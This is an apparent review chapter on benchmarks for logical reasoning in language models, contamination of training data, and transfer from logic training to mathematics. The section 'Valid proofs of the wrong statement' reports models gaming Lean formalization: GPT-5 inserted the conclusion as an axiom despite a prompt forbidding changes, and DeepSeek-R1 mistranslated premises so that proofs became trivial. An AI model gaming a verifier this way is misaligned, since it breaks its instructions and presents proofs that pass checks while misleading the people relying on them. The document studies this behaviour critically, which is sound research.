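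The easier checking task has 300 short proofs, half of them correct. To earn the point on a faulty proof, a model must also locate the first error and name its type. The table compares these scores with the lenient checker's scores for writing easy proofs.

| Model | Writing | Checking, with error located | Checking, verdict only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99% | 94% | 97% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 99% | 92% | 94% |
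| GPT-5.2 | 98% | 92% | 95% |
| o3 | 80% | 82% | 92% |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 60% | 73% | 82% |
| GPT-4.1 | 35% | 47% | 64% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 33% | 23% | 46% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 16% | 60% | 69% |
| GPT-4o | 15% | 23% | 51% |

The reasoning models lead on checking as well as writing. R1-0528 led DeepSeek-V3 by 27 points on writing and by 50 points on checking. The last column again shows how little a yes-or-no question measures. GPT-4o scored 51%, about what guessing would give, and its score fell by more than half when it had to say what was wrong.

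Part of R1's larger lead on checking comes from the older model's tendency to reject proofs. DeepSeek-V3 rejected 291 of the 300 proofs, so it earned at most 9 points on correct ones. Its score of 23% is about 69 points, so it located the first error in at least 60 of the 150 faulty proofs. It found real errors fairly often, but it also rejected almost all the correct proofs. Llama had the opposite tendency and accepted 84% of the proofs.

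Scores fall steeply on harder tasks. On one task, which uses problems from families known to be computationally hard, o3 wrote correct proofs for 22% of the problems. The smaller reasoning model o4-mini did so for 6%, compared with 57% of the easy problems.

A frontier version of the checking task has 50 proofs of 720 to 987 lines. Each proof contains 215 temporary assumptions on average, often nested five or six deep. Nine have a single planted error. Claude Opus 4.5 gave the right verdict on 69%, GPT-5.2 on 66%, Gemini 3.1 Pro on 52% and GPT-5.4 on 48%. Answering "correct" every time would have scored 82%. Arkoudas and Batzoglou infer that the models do not reliably detect the structural cues in these proofs.

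A steady rate of small slips could produce the same scores. Gemini misjudged 3% of the short proofs, which average 31 lines. If its errors were slips that are equally likely on every line, the chance of getting through an average long proof of 839 lines without one would be

$$0.97^{\,839/31} \approx 44\%.$$

The same calculation gives about 25% for GPT-5.2 and 19% for Claude Opus 4.5, but both models scored far higher. The calculation is rough because some errors on the short proofs were missed mistakes rather than false alarms. Still, it shows that a model can score below 82% on these proofs without having become worse at checking them.

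Among the top models, a higher score on one task does not always come with higher scores on the others. Claude Opus 4.5 ranked first of the four models on the long proofs but last at restoring hidden parts and filling gaps. GPT-5.4 did better than GPT-5.2 on those two tasks but scored 20 points lower at checking long proofs. Arkoudas and Batzoglou conclude that checking proofs is a separate ability from producing them. With 50 proofs, each score has a margin of error of about 13 points, so the exact order could easily change, but we would not expect reversals this large if the scores all reflected a single general skill.

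### Steps that a model writes and rejects

A reasoner with a settled grasp of the rules should also judge the same step consistently. Arkoudas and Batzoglou found that models often write a faulty step in a proof and then reject the same step when they see it alone. Their Epistemic Stability Index measures how often this kind of disagreement occurs. Writing a step counts as judging that it follows, and the model is also asked separately whether the step's conclusion follows from its premises. The more often the two judgments disagree, the less stable the model is. They report high instability even in leading models that score well on the individual tasks.

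Models' verdicts are also inconsistent within the checking task. De Morgan's law turns $\neg(\neg A \land C)$ into $\neg\neg A \lor \neg C$, and turning $\neg\neg A$ into $A$ takes a further step. GPT-5 rejected three proofs for skipping that step but accepted another that skipped it in the same way. The prompt also defined two formulas as complementary if either is the negation of the other, and GPT-5.2 applied this definition inconsistently. It denied in several proofs that $\neg B$ and $\neg\neg B$ are complementary, but in others it accepted pairs that fit the definition in the same way.

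Arkoudas and Batzoglou argue that such reversals show the models have no stable conception of what the rules mean. That may be too strong, because language models give somewhat different answers to identical prompts, as Jiang and Zhai found with GPT-4.1. The reversals need to be compared with how often a model contradicts itself when asked the same question again. The examples were also hand-picked, so they don't show how common the reversals are.

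A model that rejects its own faulty step has shown that it can apply the rule. Its proof score therefore understates its ability, and asking it to recheck each step might raise the score. Arkoudas and Batzoglou describe the reverse, more worrying case, in which models write a correct proof and later reject it. Rechecking would do harm in that case.

### Valid proofs of the wrong statement

LogicSkills can mark translations because each of its sentences was written from a formula. A problem that begins as prose has no reference formula, so a proof checker can check the model's formal proof but not whether the translation matches the English. *Do LLMs Game Formalization?* (Kim, Poiroux and Bosselut, 2026) studied this weakness with two reasoning models, GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1. The models had to translate 303 English problems into the proof language Lean and prove or refute each conclusion. Of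 these, 203 came from FOLIO and 100 from Multi-LogiEval, a test of multi-step deduction.

Lean guarantees that a theorem follows from the axioms, but in this set-up the model also writes the axioms, and Lean cannot check whether they match the English. In one FOLIO problem, the premise is that the United States won the most medals in Tokyo, and the conclusion to be tested is that it won the most at the last summer Olympics. A proof needs an extra rule connecting Tokyo with that event. DeepSeek-R1 translated the premise as a statement about the last Olympics, so the premise and conclusion became the same formula and the proof was trivial. GPT-5 translated the premise faithfully, could not reach the conclusion, and added the conclusion as an axiom.

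Lean accepted both proofs. DeepSeek-R1 then answered "true", which matches the answer key, while GPT-5 answered "uncertain". Scoring by answer therefore gave the point to DeepSeek-R1, even though its translation was less faithful.

Kim and colleagues call an error "gaming" if it makes a proof possible that a faithful translation would not allow, whatever the model's intentions. They found no systematic gaming when the models wrote axioms and proof in one pass. Left free to choose, the models declined to give a definite answer on 27% to 43% of the problems, and 94% to 98% of their definite answers were right. Multi-LogiEval has no "uncertain" label, so every such refusal counts as an error there. GPT-5 gave a definite answer to 73.5% of those problems and was right on 98.2% of these:

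$$0.735 \times 0.982 \approx 72.2\%$$

Almost the whole gap between its 72.2% accuracy and a perfect score thus comes from refusing to answer.

Kim and colleagues also tried to provoke gaming by telling the models which answer to prove. They gave each model every problem twice, asking it once to prove the conclusion true and once to prove it false. Unless the premises contradict each other, both attempts can succeed only if at least one translation is wrong. Both succeeded on 7 to 11 of the FOLIO problems. Eight problems were faulty, seven of them because their premises were contradictory, and excluding all eight left at most 4 cases. On Multi-LogiEval, both attempts succeeded on 3 to 11 problems, partly because some of the questions are ambiguous. Hinting that a literal translation might not be enough made no significant difference.

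An AI judge, Claude Opus 4.5, examined 124 wrong definite answers and rated the translation faithful in 95. Kim and colleagues take this as a sign that gaming is rare. But a valid proof from a faithful translation cannot establish a conclusion that does not follow from the premises. Unless the model's stated answer differed from what it had proved, these 95 cases must involve a faulty answer key, ambiguous or contradictory premises, or a mistake by the judge. The judge did make mistakes, such as missing that DeepSeek-R1 had translated "a design by Max" as a design that Max adores.

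The results were worse when the models had to finalize their translation before the proof. GPT-5 added axioms during the proof stage in 107 of 909 runs, although the prompt forbade any change. Over half of these additions asserted the conclusion, and they tended to come after failed proof attempts. DeepSeek-R1 did this once. Its errors were in the translation itself, so comparing the two stages cannot reveal them. On FOLIO, the share of definite answers that were correct fell from 94% to 71% for GPT-5 and to 78% for DeepSeek-R1.

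A machine-checked proof shows that a model's deductions are valid, but not that the model interpreted the problem correctly. ProofGrid states its problems in symbols, which avoids this difficulty but means that it doesn't test whether models can translate ordinary language into logic.

### A simpler logic with more rules

If the gain depended on practice with familiar logics, it should be largest in the simplest ones. *QMFOL* (Zheng, Zhao et al., 2026) generates problems in a logic even simpler than that of LogicSkills, with predicates that describe single things ("is perishable") but none that relate two things ("chased"). The generator controls the number of steps in a problem, the complexity of its rules, and the number of distractors, which are rules that share vocabulary with the problem but don't affect the answer. An AI model translates the formulas into English and back, and a theorem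 prover confirms that the answer is unchanged. The model under test labels each conclusion true, false or unknown.

| Model | Reasoning | All 2,880 problems | No distractors | 20 distractors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | High | 99.0% | 99.7% | 98.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | High | 97.4% | 98.1% | 96.4% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | On | 92.2% | 97.2% | 87.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | On | 90.9% | 92.4% | 89.8% |
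| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | High | 80.0% | 85.9% | 76.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | Off | 76.2% | 87.7% | 66.2% |
| Qwen3-32B | On | 63.5% | 76.7% | 50.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | Off | 60.3% | 68.1% | 54.7% |

High reasoning effort raised GPT-5.4's accuracy by 37 points over the same model without reasoning. The problems are split evenly among three labels, and about three quarters of the gain came from false conclusions, which the premises rule out. Without reasoning, GPT-5.4 labeled only 11.9% of these "false" and 87.7% "unknown". With high effort, it labeled 93.9% correctly. Accuracy rose by 22 points on true conclusions and 7 on unknown ones. To recognize a false conclusion, a model must look for a contradiction after failing to find a proof. Long reasoning seems to have added this second search.

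A simple logic does not guarantee a high score. The reasoning model Qwen3-32B built 89% of the countermodels in LogicSkills but got only 63.5% here, and it lost 26 points when the problems contained 20 distractors. To test whether length alone caused the drop, Zheng and colleagues padded the problems with 600 tokens of meaningless text, and accuracy fell only from 76.7% to 75.7%. The irrelevant rules caused the drop, which fits the difficulty that reasoning models had with long lists of rules.

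Subject matter also affected some models' scores. DeepSeek-V3.2 with reasoning scored 96.7% on problems about university life and 77.9% on problems about mathematics. In one mathematics problem, a premise states that every natural number is a multiple of 2, and the conclusion is that no natural number is a Mersenne number, which is a number one less than a power of 2. The premises don't connect the two ideas, so the correct label is "unknown". DeepSeek answered "true" because it used the fact that Mersenne numbers are odd, which is not in the premises. This is competent reasoning but not formal deduction, because it relies on what the words mean. The scores of Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 with high effort varied by less than two points between subjects.

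### Reasoning about rules

Unlike the logics above, higher-order logic allows statements about properties and rules themselves, as well as about the things they apply to. *HOLogicBench* (Wu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) presents 1,379 problems of this kind about law and expense claims. The model may have to decide which of two rules takes priority, how an exception modifies a rule, what two policies require when combined, which policy applies to a given employee, or whether every policy in a set meets some condition. A proof assistant verified the answers.

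The 16 configurations tested averaged 53.9%, and the best, GLM-5.3-Flash, reached 66.0%. Three models ran both with and without reasoning. The table shows how much reasoning changed their accuracy, in percentage points.

| Type of problem | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Qwen3-30B | MiniMax-M3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Priority between rules | −7.1 | −1.5 | −1.5 |
| Modifying a rule | −9.4 | −0.4 | +3.8 |
| Combining policies | +3.0 | +10.8 | +15.7 |
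| Choosing a policy | +2.2 | +10.2 | +15.8 |
| Conditions on all policies | −6.7 | −1.0 | −1.3 |
| All problems | +0.7 | +7.9 | +11.6 |

These gains are far smaller than GPT-5.4's 37-point gain on one-place predicates, and reasoning made the models slightly worse on some types. We would expect this if reasoning training helped only with logics similar to those models have practised.

But the comparison is limited, because it includes none of the strongest models in QMFOL, and its only models from OpenAI and Google are GPT-5.4-Mini (46.2%) and Gemini 3.1 Flash (54.7%). The size of the logic may also matter less than it seems. When a problem lists its policies, a question about all of them can be answered by ordinary deduction, checking each policy in turn.

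The gains do not closely follow the logic either. Most problems that involve combining policies also involve choosing one, and both types use about 25 rules on average, compared with about 7 for problems about priority. Reasoning helped most on problems with many rules. Wu and colleagues compared 52 pairs of answers and found that reasoning improved arithmetic and the application of conditions, but sometimes led to unsupported assumptions or misapplied exceptions.

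Accuracy alone also understates the benefit of reasoning. For 250 of the problems, Wu and colleagues wrote two more versions, one with a changed fact that altered the answer and one with a changed fact that did not. Reasoning raised MiniMax-M3's accuracy on the original problems only from 56.4% to 58.4%, but it raised the share of problems the model got right in all three versions from 38.0% to 47.6%.

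## Training data and transfer

A model could lead on several logic tasks because it was trained on all of them. To test this, we need to either know what the model was trained on or train one on known problems and see which other tasks it improves on.

### Seeing a problem and practising its kind

Training data can overlap with a benchmark by containing the test problems themselves, which researchers call contamination. It may also contain other problems from the same generator or a similar one, so the model trains on that kind of problem without seeing any test item.

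Logic test questions do end up in training data. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) searched the training data of Olmo 3, a family of models whose developers publish their data. The reinforcement learning data contained exact copies of at least 49.5% of the test set for ZebraLogic, a benchmark on which the developers had reported results. The developers have since fixed the error. Spiesberger and colleagues warn against treating Olmo as an exception, since outsiders could find the copies only because the data was public.

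Testing on fresh problems from a generator rules out contamination almost completely, because most generators can produce far more puzzles than any model trains on. But it cannot show whether a model has practised on the generator. Fresh puzzles have the same sentence patterns, rules and answer format as any puzzles from that generator in the training data, so a procedure that solves the training puzzles will probably solve the fresh ones too.

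In 2024, the main worry was that models had memorized individual items. Xie and colleagues checked for this by changing one statement in a training puzzle. Their check does not detect whether a model has trained on other puzzles from the same generator. Such a model will often solve the changed puzzle, because it is the same kind as those it trained on.

Spiesberger and colleagues also measured how much a model can gain from training on a benchmark's own problems. They trained a non-reasoning 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model on half of ZebraLogic, with worked solutions by Claude Opus 4.5. Its accuracy rose from 36.9% to 48.4% on the 500 puzzles it had trained on and to 43.4% on the other 500. They call gains "shallow generalization" when they extend to the rest of a benchmark but not to related benchmarks.

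The evidence that this gain was shallow is weak. Accuracy stayed flat on the related test, ARC-Challenge, but that test consists of science questions rather than logic puzzles. Many of the other 500 puzzles had also been in Olmo's earlier training data, so they were not new to the model.

Training on similar material did not always help, either. Training on reworded versions of the puzzles had little effect, and combining three kinds of rewording lowered accuracy to about 28%. Training on the most similar other texts in Olmo's data, many of them much easier zebra puzzles, lowered it to 22.9%. Finding many logic puzzles in a model's training data therefore does not establish that its logic score comes from them.

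### Logic puzzles in reinforcement learning

According to *DeepSeek-R1*, DeepSeek used about 15,000 logic questions in R1's reinforcement learning, including zebra puzzles, the kind of logic grid in ZebraLogic. Logic also supplied 10,395 of the roughly 805,000 examples in a later fine-tuning stage, or 1.3%. R1 had therefore trained on such puzzles before it scored 78.7% on ZebraLogic. To tell how much that training raised the score, we would need to test a version of R1 trained without them.

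Researchers outside the large companies train on the same kinds of puzzle, often with Reasoning Gym, a public library of about 100 problem generators with matching answer checkers. *Scaling Up RL* (2025) used 37,000 problems generated from 96 of its tasks. *Sequential Beats Joint* (2026) drew 20,000 training problems per task, including six-person knights and knaves and zebra puzzles with four houses. The seven puzzle types in *LogicPuzzleRL* (2025) also include both.

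Public training sets also contain puzzles similar to those in other tests. The data for *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (2025) include puzzles about the order of up to 50 objects, much like Jiang and Zhai's lines of people. They also include puzzles about finding a path through a network of "if-then" statements, much like the problems on which Rameshkumar and colleagues saw reasoning models' performance collapse.

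Some researchers train on part of the benchmark. *Rewarding Novel Deductions* (2026) uses 250 of ZebraLogic's 1,000 puzzles for training, 50 for validation and 700 for testing. This is a legitimate way to compare training methods, since the training set contains no test puzzles. But the scores are not comparable with those of a model that was never trained on zebra puzzles.

### Training on deduction alone

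If a model trained only on logic improves at mathematics, the improvement has to come from something the two have in common. In *How Deep Can LLMs Learn to Reason?*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained models only on logic problems from a generator called ScaleLogic and tested them on mathematics. Each problem consists of facts, rules and four candidate conclusions, and the model must pick the only conclusion that follows.

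ScaleLogic builds each problem backwards. It starts with the four conclusions and chooses premises that would imply each one. It then chooses premises for those premises, and so on, until every proof has the required depth. In a shallow example, the conclusion "Alice is not a bird" follows from "Alice is a mammal" and the rule that no mammal is a bird. "Alice is a mammal" in turn follows from "Alice has fur", "Alice is a vertebrate" and a rule connecting them. Real problems use invented words instead of "mammal" and "bird". Each new premise gets a new word, so every conclusion has only one possible proof.

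The generator then leaves one proof intact and breaks the other three by removing one randomly chosen fact or rule from each. In logics that include "not", it may instead negate part of a fact or rule. For example, without "Alice is a vertebrate", it no longer follows that Alice is not a bird. The broken proofs look complete until the model reaches the gap, so it is hard to find the answer without searching for a proof.

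Wang and colleagues varied the depth of the proofs and the richness of the logic. They trained Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model, with its thinking mode off, and rewarded it only for correct answers in the required format. They measured transfer by the model's average accuracy on eight mathematics and science tests, which was 49.4% before training.

| Logic | Example of the added kind of rule | Exponent $\gamma$ | Best average after training |
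|---|---|---|---|
| "If-then" only | If Alice is a cat, then Alice is a mammal | 1.05 | 52.0% |
| Adds "and" | If Alice is a vertebrate and has fur, then Alice is a mammal | 1.67 | 52.0% |
| Adds "not" | If Alice is a mammal, then Alice is not a bird | 1.77 | 53.9% |
| Adds "or" | If Alice is a pet, then Alice is a cat or a dog | 2.11 | 56.2% |
| Adds "all" | Anyone who is a cat is a mammal | 2.60 | 60.1% |

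The exponent describes how the cost of training grows with depth. If $T$ is the number of training steps needed to reach 90% accuracy on problems up to depth $D$, then

$$T \approx a\,D^{\gamma},$$

where $a$ is a constant for each logic. Doubling the depth roughly doubles the training needed for the simplest logic ($2^{1.05} \approx 2.1$) and multiplies it by six for the richest ($2^{2.60} \approx 6.1$).

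With the richest logic, the average score on the eight tests rose from 49.39% to 60.05%. The gains were largest in competition mathematics. Accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 21.7% to 43.8%, while accuracy on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, rose from 42.6% to 48.2%. We would expect roughly this pattern if the model had become better at reasoning without learning new facts.

The model trained longest on the richest logic, but the amount of training does not explain the whole difference. After about 100 steps in each logic, the gains still ranged from 2.3 points for the simplest to 6.3 for the richest. In richer logics, the model must do more than follow a chain of rules, because "or" leaves several possibilities open and "all" requires choosing whom to apply a rule to. Wang and colleagues give an example of how training on such rules might help in mathematics. On a problem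 whose answer is 501, the untrained model considered only one case and answered 2, and it failed in all eight attempts. The trained model noticed a second case and was right in seven of eight.

### Rewarding correct answers

Wang and colleagues then changed the training method but kept the model and problems the same. All the runs used the richest logic, proofs of up to eight levels, and the same number of training sequences.

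| Training | ScaleLogic | Eight mathematics and science tests | ZebraLogic, multiple choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.4% | 49.4% | 64.7% |
| Reward for correct answers | 90.3% | 55.7% | 75.1% |
| Reward for format only | 37.4% | 49.4% | 62.5% |
| Random reward | 32.2% | 48.1% | 61.5% |
| Imitating correct proofs | 97.3% | 24.1% | 4.1% |

Rewarding format alone did not improve the average, so the gain from rewarding correct answers is not due to format. This is stronger evidence than re-marking old responses would give, because here the model was trained to use the answer format.

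Training a model to imitate correct proofs produced the best score on ScaleLogic and by far the worst scores elsewhere. Training can therefore produce a near-perfect logic score while damaging a model's reasoning in general. Some of the damage may be to the model's ability to give a usable answer, since 4.1% is far below what guessing would achieve on a multiple-choice test.

It is less clear whether rewarding correct answers taught the model anything new. Qwen3-4B already had a thinking mode, which Wang and colleagues did not use. Rewarding correct answers lengthened its responses from 1,700 to 5,600 tokens, while the format-only and random rewards shortened them. Some of the transfer may therefore come from the model returning to long reasoning it had learned earlier. The comparison between logics does not rule this out, because responses also grew more in the richer logics.

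Much of the gain does not seem to depend on the details of ScaleLogic. Wang and colleagues trained the same model on 3-SAT, a standard puzzle in which each of several statements must be marked true or false so that every condition on a list holds. Like ScaleLogic, 3-SAT benefits from long reasoning and systematic search. After this training, the model averaged 54.2% on the eight tests, close to the 55.7% from the comparable ScaleLogic run.

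### A small model beside much larger ones

Wang and colleagues also gave ScaleLogic's richest problems to six larger models. Of the two without reasoning, GPT-4o's accuracy was close to chance at depth 8, and DeepSeek-V3.1's at depth 20. The four reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1, Kimi K2.5, Qwen3.5-397B and GPT-5.4-mini at high effort, did better, but their accuracy declined markedly beyond depth 12.

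At depth 28, the trained Qwen3-4B still scored 40%, compared with 25% for guessing. Only Qwen3.5-397B, about 100 times its size, matched it. The comparison is rough because the larger models were tested on only 30 problems at each depth. For them, a score of 40% means 12 right answers, with a margin of error of about 18 points.

The tie is clearly an effect of the training distribution and does not show that the small model reasons as well as the large one in general. The small model had been trained on problems from this generator, and the others presumably had not. In the run with proofs of up to eight levels, 98 training steps of 256 problems each, or about 25,000 problems, raised its accuracy from 34% to 90%. DeepSeek's set of 15,000 logic questions is of the same order of magnitude, so it could still have a large effect on particular tests even though it is small beside R1's other data.

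Yet the same run also improved the model's results on tests it was not trained on. Accuracy rose by 56 points on ScaleLogic, which it was trained on, and by 10 on ZebraLogic, 9 on problems about the order of objects, and 6 on the mathematics and science tests. Points on different tests are not strictly comparable, but the pattern suggests a large gain specific to the training problems and a smaller one that carries over. The two cannot be separated using the ScaleLogic score alone.

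The learned skill also has a limited range. For the two models trained on the deepest problems, with up to 12 and 14 levels, accuracy fell to chance at about three times the trained depth. Training on deeper problems raised this limit but did not remove it. Wang and colleagues conclude that failures on long problems are not built into the architecture and that better training could overcome them. Their results support this within the range they tested, but the amount of training required could become a problem. If the exponent of 2.60 held, proofs ten times as deep would take about 400 times as many training steps.

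### From grid puzzles to competition mathematics

In *When RL Suppresses Its Own Vocabulary*, Maniparambil, Karuvally and colleagues (2026) found transfer from a different kind of puzzle. They started with a 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model that had not yet had any reinforcement learning. They trained it on four grid puzzles from a public collection, including one about connecting islands with bridges, and tested it on OlymMATH-Hard, a set of 100 olympiad-style problems.

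Their measure is pass@32, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in 32 attempts. If it solves a problem with probability $p$ on each attempt, then the chance of at least one success is

$$1-(1-p)^{32}.$$

Training the model to imitate correct puzzle solutions from DeepSeek's reasoning model raised its pass@32 from 16% to 23%. Reinforcement learning on puzzles then raised it to 29%, or to 36% in a variant that also rewarded unusual correct solutions. None of this training included mathematics problems.

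A higher score on single attempts can mean that a model has learned to solve new problems, or that it more reliably solves problems it could already solve sometimes. Maniparambil and colleagues chose pass@32 to distinguish the two, and they argue that a gain in pass@32 shows the model has learned to solve new problems. This is less certain than they suggest, because a large gain can also come from raising a very low success rate to one that is still low. Under pass@32, a problem with a 0.1% chance of success per attempt counts as solved about 3% of the time, and one with a 3% chance counts as solved about 62% of the time.

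Wang and colleagues found that the share of AIME 2024 problems Qwen3-4B solved at least once in eight attempts rose from 40% to 67%. On GPQA-Diamond, that share fell from 76% to 72%, even though average accuracy rose.

The 20-point gain on OlymMATH-Hard should also be read with some caution. Each stage added only six or seven solved problems, and the gains on other mathematics tests were smaller. On HMMT, a set of 123 competition problems, the final model reached 49.6%, compared with 46.3% after imitation alone. The teachers, DeepSeek's reasoning models, had trained heavily on mathematics, so a model that imitates their puzzle solutions may also pick up habits they learned from mathematics. The gains from reinforcement learning are better evidence of transfer from puzzles, since the teachers were not involved at that stage.

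Earlier studies had reported transfer from puzzles to mathematics. Maniparambil and colleagues point out that one of them, Enigmata, included mathematics problems in its training. Logic-RL and LogicPuzzleRL trained only on puzzles, which in Logic-RL were knights-and-knaves problems. However, both studies mostly measured single attempts, and neither used a test harder than AIME 2024.

### Many tasks at once

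Training on a wider mixture of puzzles is closer to how companies train their models. In *SynLogic*, Liu, Fan and colleagues (2025) assembled 35 kinds of logic task, such as Sudoku, ciphers and puzzles about liars, and wrote their own generators for 33 of them. They used reinforcement learning to train the base version of Qwen2.5-32B, which had not yet learned to follow instructions. KOR-Bench and BBEH in the table are collections of reasoning tasks.

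| Model | KOR-Bench | BBEH | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base version | 10.9% | 3.3% | 4.5% | 68.6% |
| Developer's instruction-trained version | 54.7% | 17.5% | 10.0% | 82.2% |
| Base version after logic training | 62.2% | 25.5% | 19.6% | 82.0% |

Compared with the instruction-trained version, logic training raised the AIME 2024 score by 10 points, about three of its 30 problems, and did not raise the MATH-500 score. Liu, Fan and colleagues emphasise the gains over the base version, which were 15 points on AIME 2024 and 13 on MATH-500. The instruction-trained version is a fairer comparison because a base model often fails to answer a question properly, which is presumably why the base version scored 3.3% on BBEH.

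The logic gains have a different weakness, because several of the training tasks come from the same collections used as tests, including KOR-Bench and BBEH. Liu, Fan and colleagues confirmed that none of their generated problems is identical to a test item, but the model had still practised many of the same kinds of problem.

They also ran two larger experiments from the base version for the same number of training steps, one on mathematics and code and one that added the logic tasks. Adding logic raised the BBEH score from 18.5% to 28.6% and the KOR-Bench score from 58.6% to 65.0%. Scores on AIME 2024, GPQA-Diamond and the programming test LiveCodeBench rose by only 1 to 2 points. The logic tasks mostly improved logic scores, but they did not lower the others despite taking up part of the training.

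The run on mathematics and code alone tests transfer in the other direction. It beat the instruction-trained version by 4 points on KOR-Bench and 1 point on BBEH. If reinforcement learning on mathematics and code had produced strong general reasoning, we would expect larger gains on these tests. However, the run was small by leading companies' standards. It reached 34.5% on AIME 2024, while R1-Zero reached 77.9%.

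### Methods that fail on harder problems

Training can also teach a good method that a model abandons when problems get harder. *Not All Reasoning Generalizes* (Pang and Wang, November 2026) showed this with a task outside formal logic. The model receives the code of a function that turns one string of digits into another, along with one of its outputs, and must find two inputs that produce that output. It can work backwards through the function, or guess whole inputs and check them.

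Pang and Wang trained Qwen2.5-7B on 18 functions and tested it on six others. On problems as difficult as those in training, the model answered about 90% correctly and worked backwards in 85% of its responses. On three harder sets, it worked backwards in fewer than half of its responses. When the new functions also changed the length of the string, which the training functions never did, accuracy fell to 6%. In most failures, the model guessed digits until it reached the token limit.

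The remedy was to add easier-looking problems with only one possible input. When these made up half the training problems, the model worked backwards almost twice as often on the harder sets, and its accuracy there improved considerably. Pang and Wang suggest that a single answer makes each step of a derivation more certain, so training reinforces working backwards more clearly. Accuracy on problems of the original difficulty hardly changed, so a test at that difficulty would not have shown which model had learned the more general method.

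Transfer to mathematics was small. The average score on six tests rose from 35.1% to 35.9% with the original training and to 39.8% with the mixed training. Nine additional correct answers on the three smallest tests account for almost 90% of the gain from mixed training.

In *Boule or Baguette?*, Tong, Çakar and Pehlevan (2026) generated over 23 million propositional logic statements with machine-readable proofs and trained models to label the statements true or false. They trained one version of each model to write out the proof before answering and the other to answer immediately. They trained both versions on statements with shorter proofs, then tested them on statements with longer ones.

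The bread names in the title describe the shape of a problem set. A round loaf is a set with many different statements and fairly short proofs, and writing the proof usually helped on these sets. A long, thin loaf is a set of similar statements with long proofs. One such set used the pigeonhole principle, which says that if there are more pigeons than holes, some hole must hold at least two. On that set, the 7-billion-parameter model that answered at once outscored the one that wrote out the proof by as much as 50 points.

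In *Boule or Baguette?*, a November 2026 summary on the blog of Harvard's Kempner Institute, Tong and Çakar explain that long traces dilute the information needed for the answer. Their explanation comes from a much simpler task, in which a one-layer network decides whether one symbol leads to another along a chain. To handle chains twice as long, the network that answered immediately had to be twice as wide, while the one that listed every symbol had to be four times as wide.

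In the full paper, Tong and colleagues are more cautious about the language models. They report that the models that wrote proofs made fewer outright wrong judgements, but often failed to finish long proofs and so gave no answer. Much of the 50-point loss may therefore come from missing answers rather than bad deductions. A model that answers immediately can also do well on a narrow set of problems by learning a rule of thumb, without being able to prove anything.

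### Why the results differ

These experiments differ mainly in what the models learned from. Tong and colleagues had their models imitate fixed proofs, whereas most reasoning models develop their own traces through reinforcement learning. When Wang and colleagues used imitation, their model also did badly outside its training problems. The finding that written reasoning can lower scores by 50 points therefore applies to a kind of training that reasoning models mostly do not rely on, as Tong and colleagues acknowledge.

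Imitation did help in the grid-puzzle study, probably because the solutions the model imitated, which DeepSeek's model wrote, include plans, guesses, checks and changes of approach. These are useful in mathematics too. The proofs that Wang and colleagues used go straight to the conclusion, so a model trained only on such proofs has no examples of how to find one.

The variety of the training problems explains another part of the disagreement. Long chains of simple "if-then" rules are very uniform, and training on chains of up to 96 steps raised the mathematics and science average by only about 2 points. Training on richer rules gave five times that gain with much shorter proofs. Pang and Wang improved results on harder problems by adding a second kind of problem, and Tong and colleagues found that written proofs help most when the statements vary. The studies seem to reach opposite conclusions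 about whether training on logic produces general reasoning, but they agree that variety helps.

The size of the transfer also depends on the baseline and the metric. The gain in *SynLogic* is large compared with a base model but modest compared with an instruction-trained one. The 20-point gain on OlymMATH-Hard is for the best of 32 attempts, while the 11-point gain from ScaleLogic is in average accuracy. None of these figures measures how much logic training improves reasoning in general.

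### From small models to the strongest ones

Most of these experiments used models with 4 to 8 billion parameters and at most a few hundred training steps. They show that logic training can improve other kinds of reasoning, but not that it did so in o3 or GPT-5.6 Sol. The gains may transfer more in larger models, which have learned more mathematics where a better method could help. But larger models may also have less to gain, because they have already learned to search for and check solutions in mathematics and code.

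The evidence on model size covers a narrow range. Wang and colleagues repeated their main experiment with Qwen3-8B, and its average on the eight tests rose from 50.9% to 60.5%, almost the same gain as for the 4-billion-parameter model. The results from the 32-billion-parameter mixture are probably more relevant to a company that already trains on mathematics and code. They suggest that adding logic puzzles would raise logic scores by several points and other scores by one or two.

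Dates provide a more direct check on the large models. DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, before Wang and colleagues published ScaleLogic, so R1 cannot have been trained on that generator's problems. It still outperformed GPT-4o on the harder problems. The same argument applies to o3's countermodels, since LogicSkills appeared after o3. In both cases the lead must come from something broader than training on the test's own generator. That could still include training on related problems, because chains of "if-then" rules have been common in logic tests since RuleTaker, and R1's training included puzzles solved by eliminating possibilities.

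## Reasoning traces and model internals

Two models can reach the same score in different ways, for example one by deducing each step and the other by recalling the answers to similar problems. Researchers look for such differences in the chain of thought, also called the reasoning trace, and in the network's internal activity.

### Changing a trace midway

A model that checks its reasoning should notice when someone alters that reasoning. Von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026) tested this in *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, using nine reasoning models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters and mathematics, science and logic problems that all nine had solved. They changed each trace at one of five points, deleted everything after the change, and had the model continue eight times. The table shows the seven kinds of change and how each affected the length of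 the traces of QwQ-32B, one of the strongest models tested.

| Change to the trace | Effect on length |
|---|---|
| Another model writes the next step | +8% |
| Another model rewords the whole trace so far | −44% |
| Random characters make a step unreadable | +6% |
| A Wikipedia paragraph replaces a step | +167% |
| Another model adds a wrong step | +16% |
| Another model adds an invented mathematical fact | +18% |
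| The start of an unrelated trace replaces a step | +35% |

The models mostly recovered. In one case, a passage about slavery interrupted a model's work on a problem about a two-digit number. The model wrote "Wait, hold on", noted that the passage was off topic, and returned to the problem. Von Recum and colleagues count a model as robust on a problem if at least five of its eight continuations reach the right answer. For changes made 30% of the way through, QwQ-32B met this standard 99.3% of the time and the smallest model 65.3%. When the two models continued each other's altered traces, QwQ-32B succeeded on 97.1% and the small model on 67.1%. Recovery therefore depends mainly on which model continues the trace rather than which one began it.

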